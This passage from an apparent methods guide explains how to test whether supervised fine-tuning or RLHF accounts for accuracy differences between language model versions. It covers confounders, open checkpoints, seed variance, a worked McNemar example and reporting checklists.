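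A test set for refusals and over-flagging should include hateful texts as well as harmless ones that mention the same groups or quote insults. The tester can then compare how often each version refuses and how often it flags the harmless texts, with and without a suggested label.

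## Deciding whether the training method explains a difference

If a tester finds a gap between two versions and has good reason to think that one had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) while the other also had RLHF, the training method is a possible cause. But the versions probably differ in other ways too, and a plausible explanation can still be wrong, as the case of text-davinci-002 showed.

### Rival explanations

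| Rival explanation | How it could produce the gap | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | One version starts from a model that learned more from its initial training | Look for the base model in the developer's documents |
| Model size | A larger model often copes better with difficult texts | Look for the size, which is often secret |
| Initial training data | One base model has already read the test texts | Use texts written after both versions' training data end |
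| SFT examples | One version practised the task, or practised it with other labels | Rename the labels and see whether the gap remains |
| Reward source | Human raters, AI raters and automatic checks rewarded different answers | Look for the source in the documents |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions change the tone or the caution of the answers | Use the API with the same system prompt for both |
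| Reasoning mode | One version reasons before it answers | Match the setting, or test both versions each way |
| Answer format | The reading rule misses more of one version's labels | Count the unreadable answers and read them |
| Chance | The choice of texts, the sampling or the training run favoured one version | Repeat the runs and use a paired test |

Several of these effects can be larger than the usual gap between two versions. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several base models on the same SFT data. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5% and the one on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4%. The two base models are about the same size and the SFT was identical, so the 18-point difference came from what the base models had learned earlier. Replacing the 8B Llama with the 70B one raised the score to 53.7%.

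Changing the data within one training method can matter as much as changing the method. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares six sets of preference pairs for DPO on the Olmo 3 models. The SFT checkpoint scored 47.7% on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. After DPO, the score ranged from 49.5% to 66.9%, depending on the pairs.

Training settings, which developers seldom disclose, can also cause a difference. Lambert and colleagues took an early Tülu 3 checkpoint with an average score of 55.7 and trained it on one preference dataset with a variant of DPO. They varied the learning rate, penalty strength and number of passes through the data, and the resulting scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. PPO on the same dataset scored 54.5 and 55.5. The choice of DPO settings therefore affected the score more than the choice between DPO and PPO.

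Reasoning mode can produce a large gap between two models that have had only SFT. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons before answering scored 84.1% on Big-Bench Hard, and the one that answers directly scored 51.0%.

### What each comparison can show

The table ranks four kinds of comparison from weakest to strongest.

| Comparison | What it keeps the same | What could still explain a difference |
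|---|---|---|
| Two released products | Texts, prompts, settings and reading rule | Anything the developer changed |
| Successive checkpoints of one open model | Also the base model, its size and all earlier training | The new stage's data and settings, the extra training, chance |
| One base model trained both ways on matched data | Also the prompts and, as far as possible, the answers | Settings, imperfect matching, chance |
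| The same experiment with several random seeds | The same, with chance measured | Settings and imperfect matching |

Testing two products can show that they differ, but not why. Comparing many products helps a little. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open-weight models which of two objects was more like a third, and measured how well the answers matched people's judgments of similarity. In a regression that accounted for size, architecture and other recorded features, instruction tuning was among the strongest predictors of a good match. But a regression can adjust only for recorded features. If the instruction-tuned models also had better initial training data, the estimated effect of tuning would include some of that benefit. Many models described as "instruction-tuned"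 have also had preference training, so the result doesn't separate SFT from RLHF.

Successive checkpoints show at which stage a change happened. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ten series of open models to find out when chat models stop adapting to a user's variety of English. Its measure is 1 if replies to British and American users differ as much as the users' requests do, and 0 if they don't differ. For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after RLVR. SFT and DPO both reduced the adaptation, and RLVR barely changed it. Comparing only the base and final models would have shown just the total drop.

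Checkpoints can't show whether a change came from DPO itself or from the pairs used for it, so Kou and colleagues also repeated the DPO stage of the smallest OLMo 2 model. They added pairs in which the preferred reply was in the user's dialect, and trained control models with the same number of added pairs in standard English. With 60,000 added pairs, the models adapted more than the controls in all four training runs, by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027. If they had stopped after the first run, they would have reported an effect at least three times as large as in any later run.

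Ettinger and colleagues came close to comparing methods on matched data. They started from one SFT checkpoint of a reasoning model and trained it further using answers from a large Qwen model. More SFT on these answers lowered the checkpoint's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, which contrasted the same answers with poor ones from a small Qwen model, raised it to 72.9. The method clearly mattered, although DPO also had the poor answers to learn from. The result is weak evidence about SFT in general, because the checkpoint had probably already learned from better answers than these. Both methods lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 76.1% to 75.5% with DPO and to 72.6% with SFT.

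### Using open checkpoints

Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all have public checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. A tester who suspects that preference training makes models harsher on film reviews can run the same reviews through each checkpoint, with the same prompt and reading rule, and see where the labels change. It is best to test at least two families. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the smallest OLMo 2 model used the Tülu 3 mixture for SFT. If a change appears at SFT in both that model and Tülu 3, the base model is an unlikely cause, but the shared examples could be responsible.

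Answers need to be long enough to include the label. In the same study, which stored only the first 300 characters of each output, about seven in ten outputs from the DPO and final checkpoints reached that limit. A tester who cuts answers short could lose more labels from the later checkpoints than from earlier ones and mistake the missing labels for a loss of accuracy.

The effect of a stage also varies between families, as the scores in per cent show.

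| Test | Tülu 3 8B: SFT | DPO | Final | Olmo 3 7B Instruct: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |

DPO raised the IFEval score by eight points in Tülu 3 and hardly at all in Olmo 3. On Big-Bench Hard, it lowered Tülu 3's score by a point and raised Olmo 3's by 18. One reason DPO's effect varies is that the data change along with the method. Tülu 3's preference data included about 65,000 prompts with the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests, and the SFT stage hadn't used them. More SFT on good answers to those prompts might also have raised Tülu 3's IFEval score.

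The order of the stages is fixed, so each checkpoint shows a stage's effect only on a model that has already gone through the earlier stages. Ettinger and colleagues checked how much this matters by leaving stages out of the reasoning model's training.

| Training | Average of ten tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.8 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 | 77.4 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 | 77.9 |

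The gain on MMLU came from RLVR, with or without DPO before it. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, and the researchers selected the RLVR prompts separately for each starting point, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. An "SFT checkpoint" also may not have been trained directly from the base model. The SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct, the model that answers directly, started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint. In a test during development, starting there raised the average score by 3.3 points.

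None of these model families was trained with RLHF in the narrow sense, which uses human comparisons, a reward model and PPO. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tülu 3's preference data. Olmo 3's final stage combined automatic checks with a Qwen model's grades of answers to chat prompts, so it also trained the model on an AI rater's preferences. This might help explain why Yang and colleagues found that Olmo 3's agreement with users rose most at that stage, though nobody has tested this explanation.

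DPO and RLVR aren't interchangeable with RLHF, because they can have opposite effects from each other. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, examined the internal states of Tülu 3.1, a later release of the 8-billion-parameter model. SFT and DPO spread these states over more dimensions, while RLVR concentrated them in fewer. The best evidence on replacing RLHF with DPO comes from Lambert and colleagues, who trained a reward model on DPO's preference pairs and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. But they hadn't tuned the reward model, and two versions with the same average score can still disagree about many labels.

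### How much the random seed matters

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines them, so training a model again with another seed shows how much the result depends on chance.

Lambert and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's SFT with five seeds for the 8-billion-parameter model and three for the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average score on their benchmarks ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. DPO added 4.1 points, far more than the variation between seeds. RLVR added 0.4, about the same as that variation, although the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test that RLVR trained on, rose by 3.3 points. The larger model scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, a spread of 2.6 points between seeds, and DPO added 3.6. The researchers released the best SFT run for each size, so the public checkpoints are slightly better than a typical run.

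The spread between seeds can be much wider. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a chat model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. In the weakest run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

They also give a formula for the number of runs that each method needs if a real difference, d, is to show up nine times in ten at the usual 5% limit:

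runs per method = 2 × (3.24 × s / d)<sup>2</sup>

Here s is the standard deviation between seeds, which was 4.4 points. For a six-point difference, the formula gives 2 × (3.24 × 4.4 / 6)<sup>2</sup> = 11.3, so each method would need 12 runs. With a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as in the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, two runs would be enough. Both standard deviations come from only three runs, so these run counts are rough estimates.

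Accuracy can also be steady while individual labels change. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained the dedicated classifier RoBERTa with five seeds per task. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, yet two runs disagreed on 5.2% of the labels on average. They disagreed on 1.9% of the short film reviews in SST-2, and on 21% of WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. If chat models varied as much, two versions could disagree on about 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions because of the seed alone. A disagreement on 150 of 1,000 film reviews would need another explanation, unless many of the reviews were borderline.

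Repeating a test on the same trained model measures variation from sampling the answers, not variation between training runs. Sampling variation can be large on a small test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. On the smaller tests, one question was worth about three points. On MMLU, which has thousands of questions, Ettinger and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.2. Users can't retrain a commercial model, so their comparison of two products always rests on one training run of each.

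### A worked case

Suppose version A had only SFT and version B also had RLHF. Each labels 1,000 texts given only an instruction, and the tester counts unreadable answers as wrong. A scores 78% and B scores 84%. This difference doesn't by itself show that RLHF made the model better at judging the texts, because B may just have given fewer unreadable answers.

The tester then counts the unreadable answers and finds 50 from A and 5 from B. A was right on 780 of its 950 readable answers, or 82.1%, and B on 840 of 995, or 84.4%. Counting only readable answers shrinks the gap from 6 points to 2.3, so most of it seems to come from format.

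These percentages cover different texts, however, and the 50 that A left without a readable label may be harder than the rest. B's results on those 50 indicate whether they are. If B got 42 of them right, they account for 42 of its 60 extra correct labels, and its lead on the other 950 texts is 18. If B got 30 right, the texts were harder than average, and format explains half the lead. The tester should also read A's 50 answers. A better reading rule could recover the judgement in "Overall, a favourable verdict", but a plot summary contains no judgement to recover.

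The next step is to check whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose only A was right on 40 of the 1,000 texts and only B was right on 100. If B was right on 42 of the 50 unreadable texts, excluding those 50 leaves counts of 40 and 58. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of about 0.07, so B's remaining lead could be due to chance.

Finally, the tester adds three solved examples to the prompt. Both versions now give almost only readable answers, and both score about 87%. The tester can conclude that B did better than A with a bare instruction, largely because more of its answers were readable, and that the test found no difference when the prompt included examples. The versions may still differ in quality. If exactly one of them was right on about 100 texts, a true difference of two points in either direction would still be plausible. The examples may also have taught A both how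 to write the labels and when to use each one.

Comparing A and B does not show that RLHF improves classification, or even that RLHF made B better at following the format, though the second claim is plausible. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that RLVR cut the share of answers without the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%, while training with random rewards had no such effect. But in their SFT runs, that share ranged from 3% to 41% depending only on the seed, so A may just have been an unlucky run. B's SFT data may also have contained more one-word answers. Supporting a claim about RLHF would require starting from A's checkpoint, continuing with RLHF in some runs and an equal amount of SFT in others, and repeating both with several seeds.

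### What to report

A report on two versions should state:

- the exact identifiers, the dates of the test and the route (API or website)
- the system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting
- every prompt and solved example, and the rule for reading the label
- where the texts and their correct labels came from, and how many texts there were for each label
- the numbers of right, wrong, unreadable and refused answers, with accuracy on all texts and on those both versions labelled
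- the number of texts that only one version got right, a confidence interval for the difference and the variation between repeated runs
- what the developer has said about each version's training, with anything inferred or unknown marked as such
- which rival explanations the test ruled out and which remain

If the base model or the training data could still explain the difference, the report should say that "version B" scored higher, not "the RLHF model", because readers tend to take the second label to mean that RLHF caused the higher score.

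The training method often doesn't matter to the person running the test. Someone choosing a version to sort customer complaints needs to know each version's accuracy, refusal rate and cost on those complaints, and should pick the better one even if nobody knows why it is better. In the worked case, a buyer who can add three examples to the prompt might reasonably take the cheaper version. A researcher whose supplier replaces a version halfway through a project doesn't need to know the cause either. They can have both versions label the same few hundred texts before the old one is withdrawn, and measure the shift.

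The cause matters for predicting results on other tasks or in the next release. If B's advantage comes from following formats, it should shrink wherever the software restricts answers to the listed labels, but it may well remain if it comes from a better base model. A developer deciding whether to pay for RLHF needs to know what it adds to their own model, which they can't learn by comparing two finished products from another company.
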